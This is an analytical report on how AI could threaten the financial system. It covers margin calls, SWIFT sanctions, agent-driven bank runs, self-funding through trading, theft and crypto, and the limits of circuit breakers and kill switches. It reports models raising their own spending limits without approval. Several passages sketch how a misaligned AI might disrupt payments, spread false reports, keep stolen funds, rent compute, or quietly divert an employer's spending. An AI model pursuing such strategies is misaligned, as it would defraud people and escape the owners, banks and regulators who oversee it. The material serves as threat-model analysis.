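In March 2020, when the pandemic reached Europe and America, clearing houses' initial margin requirements rose by about $300 billion, according to a 2022 review by the Basel Committee and two other bodies that set international standards. Variation margin calls peaked at about $140 billion in one day. Funds even sold US government bonds, which investors normally buy in a panic. The Federal Reserve had to buy huge amounts of bonds before the market calmed.

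British pension funds went through something similar in September 2022, mostly through direct contracts with banks rather than through clearing houses. Government bond prices fell sharply after the government announced unfunded tax cuts. Funds that had borrowed against bonds had to provide more collateral and sold bonds to raise the cash, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England stopped this spiral by buying £19.3 billion of bonds over about two weeks.

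If a member of a clearing house cannot pay, the clearing house takes over its positions and closes them, often at a loss. Suppose closing them costs $500 million. The loss falls on several pools of money in a fixed order:

| Source | Amount available | Amount used |
|---|---|---|
| The failed member's margin | $300 million | $300 million |
| The failed member's share of the default fund | $50 million | $50 million |
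| The clearing house's own capital set aside for defaults | $25 million | $25 million |
| The other members' shares of the default fund | $1 billion | $125 million |

The default fund is money that all members pay in beforehand. Here it absorbs the loss easily, and the surviving members top it up afterwards. International standards require the most complex clearing houses, and those important in several countries, to hold enough to cover losses if their two largest members fail in extreme but plausible conditions.

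A default fund absorbed such a loss in September 2018, when the Norwegian power trader Einar Aas could not meet a margin call at Nasdaq's clearing house in Stockholm. His positions lost €114 million more than his collateral covered. Nasdaq paid €7 million, and the other members' default fund paid the remaining €107 million, about two thirds of what it held. The members refilled the fund within days, and the market kept working.

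The protection would be weaker if several large members failed together, because the same banks belong to many clearing houses. In 2017 a group of international regulators examined 26 clearing houses and found that 11 of the roughly 300 members each belonged to between 16 and 25 clearing houses. If one of those 11 stopped paying, clearing houses around the world would try to sell its positions at the same time and would turn to mostly the same surviving banks to cover the losses.

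Margin calls can also limit what ordinary investors may buy. Just after 5 a.m. on 28 January 2021, the American clearing house NSCC sent an automated notice to the stockbroker Robinhood, whose customers were buying enormous numbers of shares in the video-game retailer GameStop. Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, later testified to Congress that the notice showed a shortfall of about $3 billion in the firm's required deposit. NSCC waived most of this before the market opened, but Robinhood still had to deposit about $700 million, and it stopped its customers from buying GameStop and several other shares that day.

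A program had applied the rules correctly, and millions of investors lost the ability to buy a particular share. An AI that controlled the margin calculation could cause the same kind of disruption deliberately, though a sudden demand for billions of dollars would quickly get senior people involved. It might also raise margins without touching the clearing house's software, by trading in a way that makes prices more volatile. That could be expensive, because the AI would have to pay the higher margin on its own positions.

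### What happened to the Iranian and Russian banks cut off from SWIFT

Governments have already cut chosen banks off from parts of the financial system. The best-known cases involve SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium that carries payment instructions between banks in more than 200 countries and territories but does not hold or move the money. If a bank in Dubai wants a bank in Frankfurt to pay €1 million from its account there, SWIFT carries the instruction and the Frankfurt bank updates the balances.

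In March 2012 SWIFT disconnected about 30 Iranian banks after the European Union banned it from serving banks under EU sanctions. Iranian companies could no longer make or receive most ordinary international payments. Iran's oil exports roughly halved between 2011 and 2013, but the disconnection was only one cause. The EU also stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012, and the United States threatened foreign banks that handled payments for it.

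Iran rerouted some of its trade. Buyers in China and India paid into local accounts, which Iran could mostly spend only on those countries' goods. Other payments went through exchange houses or moved through Turkey as gold. Trade continued, but these methods cost more and took longer, and some of the middlemen stole or went to prison.

SWIFT reconnected most of the Iranian banks in 2016, after Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme. In 2018 the United States left that agreement and brought back its sanctions. The EU opposed this and forbade European companies to comply with some of the sanctions. SWIFT, a European cooperative, still suspended several Iranian banks that November, saying that it was protecting the stability of the wider financial system. The US Treasury secretary had warned that SWIFT itself could face sanctions. SWIFT followed American policy because losing access to the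 dollar would have been far worse for it than losing its Iranian customers.

The Russian case was larger. In March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect seven Russian banks, including VTB, the country's second largest. It left out Sberbank, the largest, and Gazprombank because European countries were still paying for Russian oil and gas through them. It added Sberbank to the list in June.

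Payments inside Russia kept working. Russia had begun building its own messaging system in 2014, when Western politicians first discussed removing the country from SWIFT. It had also moved the processing of domestic card payments to a national company, so Russians could still use their Visa and Mastercard cards in local shops after both companies left, though not abroad.

Much of Russia's foreign trade moved to banks that SWIFT still served, and to China's currency, the yuan. Its share of payments for Russian exports rose from almost nothing before the invasion to about a third by the end of 2023. The Russian economy shrank by only 1% to 2% in 2022 and grew the next year, helped by high energy prices and military spending.

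Other sanctions may have hurt more. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, roughly half the total. Euroclear held most of the frozen money, around €190 billion, and was technically able to pay it out, but the law forbade it. In December 2023 the United States threatened to punish foreign banks that helped Russia's military industry. Many Chinese and Turkish banks then delayed or returned Russian payments during 2024, although their software had not changed.

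These cases make it doubtful that control of SWIFT's software would give an AI the same power. If a fault or an attack stopped messages from reaching one bank, its partners would want to help. They could telephone, use another network, or send payments through a third bank, as firms have done in real outages. Under sanctions, such help is illegal. A bank that helps may be fined billions of dollars or lose its access to the dollar, and courts and police enforce those penalties. An AI could not punish other banks for helping unless it also controlled or deceived the governments and regulators that can.

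As with fraud screening, an AI that checked payments against sanctions lists for many banks could still use the law as a pretext to hold up a chosen company's payments, perhaps for long enough to bankrupt it. Staff may take anywhere from an hour to several weeks to release a payment, and they tend to be careful because wrongly releasing one can cost far more than wrongly holding one. This would be harder to do to a large country or company, which could appeal directly to ministers and central bankers.

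### Could customers' AI agents speed up a bank run?

Banks are vulnerable to runs because they lend out most of the money that depositors can withdraw. AI agents that move money for customers could make runs faster. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised this danger in a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026 (Barr 2026, *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*).

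Until now a customer has had to order each transfer. Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) reports Barr's concern that an agent could notice a better interest rate elsewhere, or signs of trouble at the bank, and move the money at once. If many customers used similar agents, a run could develop within minutes, before the bank could raise cash or regulators could step in. This could happen even if the agents were working exactly as their owners wanted, and CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* notes that his warning included legitimate agents.

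At a US congressional hearing, the economist Simon Johnson gave an even shorter estimate. He expected deposits to leave in "seconds, not minutes" once AI systems spotted a weakness, according to Citizen Portal's unsigned summary, *Lawmakers and experts warn agentic AI could accelerate bank runs*. He also said the exact effects were uncertain, and neither he nor Barr appears to have based the timing on an experiment.

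The run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 shows how fast people can already withdraw their money. The bank had about $173 billion in deposits at the end of 2022, mostly from technology companies and their investors. On 8 March it announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Many customers urged each other on in messages and on social media, and the next day customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits. They had asked for another $100 billion by the following morning, when regulators closed the bank. In 2008, customers of Washington Mutual, a larger bank, took ten days to withdraw $16.7 billion.

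If the $42 billion left Silicon Valley Bank over ten hours, withdrawals averaged $70 million a minute. Agents that withdrew the same amount in ten minutes would move $4.2 billion a minute, 60 times as fast. The bank could not borrow enough from the Federal Reserve in a day, partly because it had not placed enough collateral there beforehand. With ten minutes, even a well-prepared bank would have to rely on credit it had arranged in advance.

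Limits on transfers would slow agents down, but perhaps not by enough. Suppose a bank has a million customers, each with $20,000 on deposit and a limit of $5,000 a day on instant transfers. If every customer's agent sent the maximum, the bank would lose $5 billion of its $20 billion in deposits on the first day, about the same share as Silicon Valley Bank lost. The bank could lower the limit or suspend instant transfers, but that might frighten customers who had not yet moved their money.

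Ordinary savers have less reason to run, because the US government insures deposits up to $250,000 per customer at each bank. About 94% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured. *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) used payment records to identify 22 American banks that suffered runs in March 2023, and found that large institutional depositors drove the runs, rather than many small ones. Agents that manage companies' cash may therefore be more dangerous to a bank than agents that manage personal savings. Agents may still move insured savings to earn more interest, which would also drain a bank's cash.

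Most of those 22 banks survived, mainly by borrowing. Money that leaves one bank arrives at another, so the banking system keeps it, and a central bank can lend to the bank that is short. A run on every bank at once is harder to imagine, since depositors would need somewhere else to put their money. They might choose government bonds, money-market funds or banknotes, but most of the money they paid would still end up in someone's bank account.

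The authorities also need time to decide how to respond, and in 2023 they had a weekend. Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday, and on Sunday evening the US government promised to protect all its depositors and the Fed announced a new lending programme for other banks. Instant payment systems work through the weekend, so if companies' AI agents had been able to use them for large transfers, other weak banks might have lost much of their deposits before those announcements.

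Infobae reports that Barr wants banks to verify an agent's identity strictly, obtain the customer's explicit consent to each action and impose technical limits on what the agent can do. Banks told the Fed that agents already try to act in customers' accounts, and that the banks cannot confirm whether the customer has authorised them. Barr did not say how many such cases there have been. Requiring consent to each action would restore much of the delay that human involvement creates, but it would also remove much of the convenience that makes people want an agent.

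Limits work only if the agent cannot change them. *Bankansturm in Minuten*, an article on the cryptocurrency news site BTC-ECHO, reports that researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten AI models on digital wallets from the cryptocurrency company Circle, and that nine raised their own spending limits without a person's approval. A bank can avoid this weakness by keeping the limit in its own software, where the customer's agent has no permission to change it.

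A misaligned AI could start such a run with a convincing false report about a bank, much as bad advice misled the traders in Ross and colleagues' simulated market. The bank could deny the report, but proving that it has enough money takes time. Agents that checked several sources before moving money would be harder to fool, provided the sources had not all copied the same report.

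## Could an AI turn access to finance into money it keeps?

An AI with access to trading or payment systems could probably gain and keep millions of dollars, perhaps hundreds of millions, but it would find it much harder to keep as much as a large state spends. Large trades push prices against the trader, banks and police recover some of what thieves take, and an AI cannot open a bank account in its own name. Karnofsky's argument that AIs could fund themselves by trading depends on how much money an AI could keep despite these obstacles.

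### How buying pushes up the price

A trader who wants a lot of a company's shares uses up the cheapest offers first and then has to pay more. In many markets, the resulting change in price, called price impact, roughly follows a square-root rule:

impact = daily volatility × √(order size / daily volume)

Daily volatility is the typical size of a day's price move. If it is 2% and the trader buys a tenth of the shares traded that day, the price rises by 2% × √0.1, or about 0.6%.

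The full rule also multiplies the result by a constant that varies between shares. *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024) used eight years of account-level records for all the liquid shares on the Tokyo Stock Exchange and found an average constant of 0.84, which would reduce the 0.6% to about 0.5%. For Apple shares, *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) estimated 0.69, or 0.34 after correcting for bias. The Apple estimate is less certain because Vasaikar had to work out which anonymous orders belonged together.

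Trading slowly doesn't reduce price impact much. Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025) found in *The "double" square-root law* that impact in the Tokyo data depended on the total amount bought and hardly at all on how long the buying took. When they shuffled the traders' identities and grouped the orders into imaginary large purchases, those purchases followed the same rule. This suggests that an AI couldn't avoid the cost by spreading its orders over many accounts, and that a million copies of it acting on one forecast would have to share one limited profit.

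For example, suppose an AI knows that a share will soon be worth 0.5% more. Volatility is 2%, and $1 billion of the shares trade each day. The AI should stop buying once its own purchases have pushed the price up by 0.5%, because any further shares would lose money. By the simple rule, that happens at 6.25% of daily volume, or $62.5 million. On average, the AI will have paid about two thirds of the 0.5% in impact, so its profit is 0.17% of $62.5 million, or about $104,000.

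If the AI could forecast every American share equally well on every trading day, and $600 billion of shares traded daily, it would make about $16 billion a year before subtracting the cost of selling the shares. That is a huge sum for a trader, and about a fifth of what Britain spent on its military in 2024. But a reliable 0.5% forecast for a share that moves 2% a day is far better than any forecast professional funds are known to have.

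Profit would rise steeply with better forecasts, though. An AI that foresaw moves of 1% could buy four times as much and earn twice as much on each dollar, so it would make eight times the profit, or about $125 billion a year. Those profits probably wouldn't last, because other traders would notice that they kept losing to the same orders and offer fewer shares, and rival AIs would find the same opportunities.

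### Why the best funds stay small

Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund has perhaps the best long record in quantitative trading. According to Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the fund earned about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. At that rate, $10 billion would grow to about $1.6 trillion in ten years. Renaissance instead kept the fund at around $10 billion and paid out the profits, mostly to its own staff, probably because the same strategies would not have worked with a hundred times the money.

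Renaissance's larger funds for outside investors use slower strategies and have done much worse. In 2020 the main one lost about 20%, while Medallion gained 76%.

A small account doesn't have this capacity problem, but it takes time to grow. At 66% a year, $1 million would need more than 13 years to become $1 billion. Borrowing can speed this up, at the risk of losing most of the money. Situational Awareness, a human-run hedge fund that bets on AI companies, gained 439% in the first half of 2026 and then lost 65% in the third quarter, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter*. It was still up 88.5% for the year, but it had to sell a large part of its shares to the trading firm Citadel after AI stocks fell.

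An AI might also trade on stolen information. In 2015, American authorities charged a group of hackers and traders with stealing company press releases before publication and trading on them. The Securities and Exchange Commission put their profits at more than $100 million over five years. A capable AI might steal more and trade on it faster, but investigators look for accounts that repeatedly buy just before good news.

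### Language models in trading contests

Public tests give little sign that current language models can beat the market. The best-known is Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1. In its first season, in October and November 2025, six models traded cryptocurrencies for 17 days with $10,000 each. Only the two Chinese models made a profit, according to Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*. The dollar results in Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* add up to a loss of about $16,800, or 28% of the starting money.

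In the next season, eight models traded American technology shares in four contests and lost about a third of their capital, according to Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*. In Hong Kong, ten models traded mainly currencies in a test described in HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*. A much larger experiment, DX Terminal Pro, let people put their own ether, a cryptocurrency, into accounts that an AI agent traded for them. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

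| Test | Starting money | Entrants | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first season, 2025 | $10,000 each | 6 models | 17 days | 2 made a profit; returns from +22% to −63% |
| Alpha Arena, season 1.5, 2025 | $10,000 per model per contest | 8 models in 4 contests | 2 weeks | 6 of 32 results were profitable |
| DX Terminal Pro, 2026 | 4,984 ether in total | 3,505 accounts, all using one Qwen model | 21 days | 16.2% made a profit; the median account lost about half |
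| Hong Kong currency test, 2026 | $100,000 each, possibly simulated | 10 models | 6 weeks | Returns from +9.9% to −15.1% |

Luck could explain why two models had more than doubled their money midway through the first Alpha Arena season. *Zero alpha* (Ross, 2025) simulated random trading with similar borrowing and found that it did as well as the leader about 10% of the time. At that rate, at least one of six independent random traders would match the leader nearly half the time. By the end of the contest, one of the two models had lost almost all its gains, and the other's had shrunk to 22%.

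Grok 4.20's results are the best evidence of trading skill. It made money in all four contests of the following season, with an average gain of 12%, according to ForkLog. The other seven models made money in only two of their 28 attempts. But the four contests covered the same two weeks, so one good guess about technology shares could have helped Grok in all of them.

The DX Terminal Pro results reflect fees as much as judgement. Each trade cost 2.3%, so an agent that traded its whole balance thirty times would lose half of it even if prices never moved. The agents also tended to make the same trades, as the experiments on similar models would suggest, with 1,544 of them buying the same token within an hour. Barton and colleagues later ran a second group of agents, mostly with simulated money and lower fees, and those lost money too.

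Researchers can get larger samples by replaying past markets, provided the models haven't memorized what happened. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran six small and mid-size models 91 times on American shares from 2020, 2022 and 2026. Some runs hid the companies' names and the dates. No run produced significant alpha, the part of a return that general market movements and investment styles don't explain. Pairs of runs that differed only in their random starting number ended an average of 5.2 percentage points apart, so a single good run is weak evidence of skill.

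A model can also earn a high return while choosing shares poorly. Klement's *AI cannot pick stocks* describes a Tsinghua University replay of the Chinese market in which the best model returned 85.3%, compared with 36.9% for the index. After the researchers removed the effects of market movements and investment styles, only one of the ten models, Claude Opus 4.7, had a positive alpha, at 0.2%.

These tests don't show what a stronger AI could do. The entrants lacked the private data and fast connections that trading firms have, and developers have since released better models. Business Standard quotes Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, who expects anyone with a successful AI strategy to keep it secret. So public contests will tend to attract strategies that don't work.

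Trading may not be an AI's best way to earn money, either. In CEO-Bench, a Princeton simulation of running a start-up for 500 days, most models went bankrupt, but Claude Fable 5 turned $1 million into about $47 million in its better run, according to 金融界's *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026). Claude Fable 5 had only two runs, and simulated customers can't sue or switch to a competitor that isn't in the simulation. Still, a profitable business has one advantage over trading for an AI, because it can grow without pushing a market price against itself.

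### How much stolen money survives

Theft could bring in money much faster. People, not AIs, committed the four crimes below, but the cases give some idea of how much a thief gets to keep.

In February 2016, hackers sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 payment orders in the name of Bangladesh's central bank, totalling $951 million. The New York Fed blocked 30 and paid the other five, worth $101 million. A misspelt name led a bank to question a $20 million transfer to Sri Lanka, and that money came back. The other $81 million reached a bank in Manila, and much of it went through casinos, which Philippine money-laundering law did not yet cover. The thieves had picked a weekend that ran into a Philippine public holiday, so offices in Bangladesh, the United States and the Philippines were seldom open at the same time. Bangladesh later got back about $15 million from the Philippines.

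C&M Software connects smaller Brazilian financial institutions to the central bank's payment systems. In 2025 one of its employees sold his login details for about 15,000 reais, less than $3,000, according to the police. Thieves used them to drain accounts that C&M's customers held at the central bank. Brazil's federal police put the losses at more than 813 million reais, or about $150 million. The police froze 270 million reais in one account, and part of the rest was converted into cryptocurrency.

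In 2025, hackers took about $1.5 billion of ether from the crypto exchange Bybit, a theft the FBI blamed on North Korea. Two months later, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said 3.8% of it was frozen, about 69% was still traceable and about 28% had "gone dark". Traceable coins are visible on a public ledger, but nobody can recover them without the thief's key or the help of whoever holds them.

The 2026 case involved AI only as a tool. According to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), the chairman of Fideuram, the private bank of Intesa Sanpaolo, received a WhatsApp request that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive. A caller using an AI copy of a well-known lawyer's voice then confirmed the request. The chairman had his finance department send €95 million abroad, mainly to China and Hong Kong. Fideuram soon noticed irregularities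 and alerted banks and authorities in several countries, which recovered roughly €53 million. About €36 million disappeared after the thieves converted it into cryptocurrency. Reuters' anonymous sources did not account for the remaining €6 million.

| Case | Attempted | Taken | Recovered or frozen | Share of amount taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Bank, 2016 | $951 million | $101 million | About $35 million | 35% |
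| C&M Software, 2025 | Not published | Over 813 million reais | At least 270 million reais | About a third |
| Bybit, 2025 | Not published | About $1.5 billion | About $57 million | 3.8% |
| Fideuram, 2026 | Not published | €95 million | About €53 million | 56% |

In four famous cases, banks and police recovered a third to a half of the money stolen through banks, but very little of what was stolen as crypto. The sample is small and leaves out undiscovered thefts, but thieves seem able to keep tens of millions of dollars from a bank and hundreds of millions from a crypto exchange. The crimes depended more on deceiving or bribing people, or on gaining trusted access, than on exceptional intelligence. An AI that already ran a bank's payments would have that access from the start.

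### Accounts, owners and wallets

A bank has to identify the person or company behind each account, and no country recognises an AI as a legal person that can own property. An AI could still use an account that belongs to someone else. Some brokerage customers already let AI agents trade for them. The US head of the broker Moomoo estimates that agents could carry out about 20% of its trading volume by the end of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds*. But the customer owns the money, sees the balance and can revoke the agent's access.

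A company would give an AI more cover. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American law may allow software to control a limited liability company that has no human members. Courts have not accepted this, and a bank would probably still want to know which people run the company. In practice an AI would need a person to sign for it, whether an ally, an employee or someone it had deceived.

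Identity checks often fail to stop people who have a helper. North Korean IT workers have used stolen identities to get remote jobs at American companies. Christina Chapman, an American, kept the workers' company laptops at her home in Arizona and helped with their wages. She was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison in 2025. Prosecutors said the scheme deceived 309 companies and brought in $17 million. An AI that can do office work could earn money the same way, but its helper would be the person most likely to be arrested, confess or keep the money.

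An AI would not need such a helper at first to hold cryptocurrency. The network accepts a payment from any person or program that has the wallet's private key, which is a long secret number. In 2024 an AI chatbot called Truth Terminal persuaded the investor Marc Andreessen to give it $50,000 in bitcoin. Its admirers later sent it tokens that were briefly worth over $1 million. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, looked after the wallet, but the technology did not require a person to do so.

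How easily an AI could keep stolen cryptocurrency depends on the type. Stablecoins, tokens that companies issue and promise to keep at a fixed value, usually a dollar, are convenient for buying things. But the two largest issuers, Tether and Circle, can blacklist an address, which freezes the tokens there. Tether has frozen billions of dollars' worth. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer with that power, so thieves usually exchange other tokens for them quickly. An AI could do this within minutes of a theft, before anyone had asked for a freeze.

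The AI would face difficulties again when it spent the money. Bitcoin and ether payments leave a permanent public record, and the large exchanges that turn coins into dollars check their customers and refuse coins linked to known thefts. A thief can obscure the trail by swapping coins repeatedly, but this costs money, and large sums stand out on the services that make it easy. Storing the coins for a long time is also risky. In 2022 the US government seized about 94,000 bitcoins, then worth $3.6 billion, of the roughly 120,000 stolen from the exchange Bitfinex six years earlier. Investigators had found the keys in a suspect's online storage account. An AI also has to keep its keys on some computer, and whoever seizes that computer may get the money.

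North Korea has done all this repeatedly. The research firm Chainalysis estimates that North Korean hackers stole about $2 billion in crypto in 2025, and United Nations investigators say such thefts help pay for the country's weapons. But North Korea has a territory where foreign police can't arrest anyone, and many people abroad who turn crypto into cash and goods. An AI would have to recruit such people and find somewhere it could operate safely.

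### Enough to rent computers, or enough to rival a state?

Suppose an advanced AI chip rents for $3 an hour. The €36 million missing from Fideuram, about $41 million, would rent around 1,560 chips for a year. If each chip does 10^15 operations a second, and one copy of a human-level AI needs 10^14, as Karnofsky assumes, those chips could run about 15,000 copies continuously. That is a tiny fraction of his 300 million, but it might be enough to write software, deceive people and earn more money. Some small computing marketplaces accept crypto, so an AI could probably rent modest amounts without much scrutiny. Large cloud companies would ask more about a new customer who wanted thousands of chips, and they could switch the chips off.

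Rivalling a state takes far more money. The United States spent nearly $1 trillion on its armed forces in 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The money stolen from Bybit would have covered about 13 hours of that spending. An AI that wanted its own chip factories or weapons would also have to deal openly with suppliers, landowners and governments for years, and any of them could refuse its money.

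The most plausible way for an AI to command hundreds of billions of dollars would be to manage other people's money. The asset manager BlackRock manages more than $10 trillion for its clients, and a large company's purchasing department spends billions of the company's money. An AI in charge of such spending could rent computers in the company's name, so it wouldn't need a wallet and there would be no theft to trace. If the purchases looked useful to the business, auditors might take months to notice the misuse.

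The AI would keep this money only as long as the owners, banks and courts let it. A board that found out could appoint new signatories, and a court could freeze the accounts. Russia lost the use of its frozen reserves in much the same way, although it had an army, a legal claim to the money and years to prepare.

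## How well do circuit breakers, trading halts and kill switches work?

Trading controls are good at containing one firm's mistake or a sudden plunge in one share, so an AI that caused either would probably do limited damage. They are less reliable when many firms sell together over several minutes, and the markets for currencies, government bonds and cryptocurrencies have no halt that covers all trading venues. An order for US shares has to pass the broker's limits and is then subject to the exchange's price bands and market-wide halts. Exchanges can also cancel a few kinds of trade afterwards.

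### Limits at the broker

SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, covers every American broker that trades directly on an exchange or gives its customers direct access. The broker's systems must reject orders that would breach a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an obviously wrong price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker must generally keep these checks under its own "direct and exclusive control", so a customer's AI agent should not be able to loosen them.

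The European Union's rules for firms that trade by algorithm, known as RTS 6, are more detailed. Since 2018 they have required limits on the price, value and volume of each order and on how many messages a firm sends to an exchange. A strategy must also be switched off after it has traded a preset number of times, until a designated employee turns it back on. Firms must monitor trading in real time, with alerts that arrive within five seconds of a problem.

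Neither set of rules specifies the actual limits. Suppose a broker allows a customer $5 million per order and $200 million a day. The first limit would block a $50 million sell order from a faulty program, but a program that sent orders of $4 million each could send 50 before the daily limit stopped it. That would be more than enough to crash the price of a thinly traded share.

A warning that a person can dismiss protects less than a hard limit. When a Citigroup trader mistyped an order in May 2022, a pop-up listed 711 warnings, but he could see only the first 18 lines without scrolling, according to the British regulators who fined the bank. He could override the warnings, and Citigroup had no hard block that would have rejected the whole order.

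### Kill switches

RTS 6 also requires a kill switch, which must work immediately and at every exchange where the firm has placed orders. The SEC's rule does not explicitly require one, though American exchanges offer kill switches to brokers.

Kill switches for AI models seem less common. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or protocols for reporting failures. That figure covers banks' AI in general, so it doesn't show how many trading programs lack a kill switch.

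A kill switch stops new trades but leaves the firm with whatever it has already bought or sold. Suppose a trading firm has just bought $80 million of shares and is about to sell index futures to protect itself against a fall. If someone uses the switch at that moment, the firm holds the shares unprotected, and a 3% drop costs it $2.4 million. Staff therefore have a reason to hesitate when they are unsure whether anything is wrong. They also have to know which program to stop, and Knight Capital's engineers took 45 minutes to stop a faulty one in 2012.

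Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said in a 2024 speech that trading algorithms need internal stop limits and human oversight, including a kill switch. He also said that a manager who chooses a complex model over a simpler one should be responsible for any harm the added complexity causes. Hall was giving his personal views in the speech, which was reported in Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*.

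### Price bands for a single share

American exchanges use a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down to limit how far a share's price can move within a few minutes. Shares in large companies cannot trade more than 5% above or below a reference price, which follows the share's average price over the previous five minutes. The band is 10% for most smaller companies, and wider for shares that cost $3 or less.

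For a large company's share with a reference price of $100, the band runs from $95 to $105. If the lowest offer falls to $95, traders have 15 seconds to buy the shares offered at that price. If they don't, the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause on every US exchange. Trading restarts with an auction. In the last 25 minutes of the day, the band doubles in width and runs from $90 to $110.

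Because the reference price follows the market, a slow fall may never trigger a pause. If a share drops steadily by 1% a minute, its five-minute average is roughly its price two and a half minutes ago, so it trades about 2.5% below that average. The reference price changes only when the average has moved by at least 1%, and then stays fixed for at least 30 seconds, so the share could trade about 4% below the reference price. That is still inside the band, so the share could lose a quarter of its value in half an hour without a pause.

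A trading pause gives people time to check the news, but it doesn't necessarily calm the market. In *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, Hautsch and Horvath (2019) found that traders on Nasdaq used pauses to work out a better price, but that volatility was higher and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider afterwards.

### Halts for the whole market

The American market-wide circuit breaker depends on how far the S&P 500 falls from the previous day's close. If the index closed at 7,000, the levels for the next day would be:

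| Fall | Index level | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 6,510 | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13% | 6,090 | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% | 5,600 | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day. If the index closed at 7,000 and the next day fell to 6,500, recovered to 6,700 after the halt and then dropped to 6,500 again, trading would continue until the index reached the 13% threshold at 6,090. Index futures also stop trading during these halts, so investors can't move their selling there. The current thresholds date from 2013 and replaced higher ones that the market didn't reach in the 2010 flash crash.

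People can also close the market manually. The SEC may suspend all share trading for up to 90 days if the president does not object. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American share markets stayed shut until 17 September. European exchanges mostly pause trading in individual shares and restart it with an auction, and Europe has no equivalent of the S&P 500 breaker.

### Cancelling trades afterwards

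Since October 2022, American exchanges have rarely cancelled a trade made inside the price bands during regular hours. Outside regular hours, they can generally cancel trades in a share priced above $50 if the trade price was at least 6% away from the reference price. An investor who sold a $100 share for $93 before the market opened could have the sale cancelled, usually by asking within 30 minutes, but a sale at $95 would stand.

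Exchanges avoid cancelling trades partly because doing so can harm people who did nothing wrong. For example, a trader might buy shares at $15 during a crash and sell them at $38 ten minutes later. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, she has sold shares she doesn't own and must buy them back at the current price. A trader who expects this may not buy during the next crash, when buyers are most needed.

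In June 2024, a fault made the price bands wrong, and Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares, which had been trading at about $627,000 each, appeared to change hands at $185.10. The body that runs the shared price feed said new software might have caused the problem with the bands. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) paused trading in the shares and later cancelled the trades made at extremely low prices.

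But during the pause, some customers of Interactive Brokers ordered shares at whatever price was available, expecting to pay about $185 a share. When trading resumed, some paid as much as $742,000 a share. The exchange refused to cancel those purchases, and Interactive Brokers lost about $48 million.

### Halts in practice: 2015, 2016 and 2020

On the morning of 24 August 2015, after a sharp fall in Chinese shares, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, according to an SEC staff study. Many of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which own a collection of shares and trade like a single share. One fund, which held equal amounts of every company in the S&P 500, briefly fell more than 40%, while the index was down only about 5%.

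Arbitrageurs normally close such gaps, but that morning trading in many of the shares the funds owned was paused or had not yet started, so arbitrageurs couldn't sell those shares or be sure what they were worth. With nobody buying the funds, their prices kept falling and more pauses followed.

The bands also slowed the recovery. If a fund worth $95 reopens at $70, a 5% band stops it from trading above $73.50, and a fast rise can trigger another pause. The exchanges have since changed the auctions that reopen paused securities. An auction without enough buyers or sellers can now continue and gradually allow a wider range of prices.

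China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index hit the 5% threshold in the early afternoon. After trading resumed, it took about seven minutes to hit the 7% threshold. On 7 January the market was open for less than 15 minutes in total before it closed for the day. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

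The American breaker was much less disruptive in March 2020, when the pandemic drove the S&P 500 down by 7% on four days:

| Date | Halt began | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

On three of the four days, the index ended lower than it had been at the halt. Investors had good reasons to think companies were worth less, and a 15-minute halt couldn't change those reasons. But trading resumed in an orderly way each time, and the index never reached the 13% level. A group of exchanges and trading firms reviewed the episode in 2021 and concluded that the halts had helped calm the market, though the exchanges were judging their own safeguard, as CME was in 2010.

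### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

China's regulator blamed its breaker's failure partly on the "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before a halt and so bring it on. An investor who needs cash by the end of the day can wait out a 15-minute halt, but she has to sell now if the market is about to close until tomorrow. China's two trigger levels were also only two percentage points apart, so everyone who returned after the first halt knew that the market could soon close for the day.

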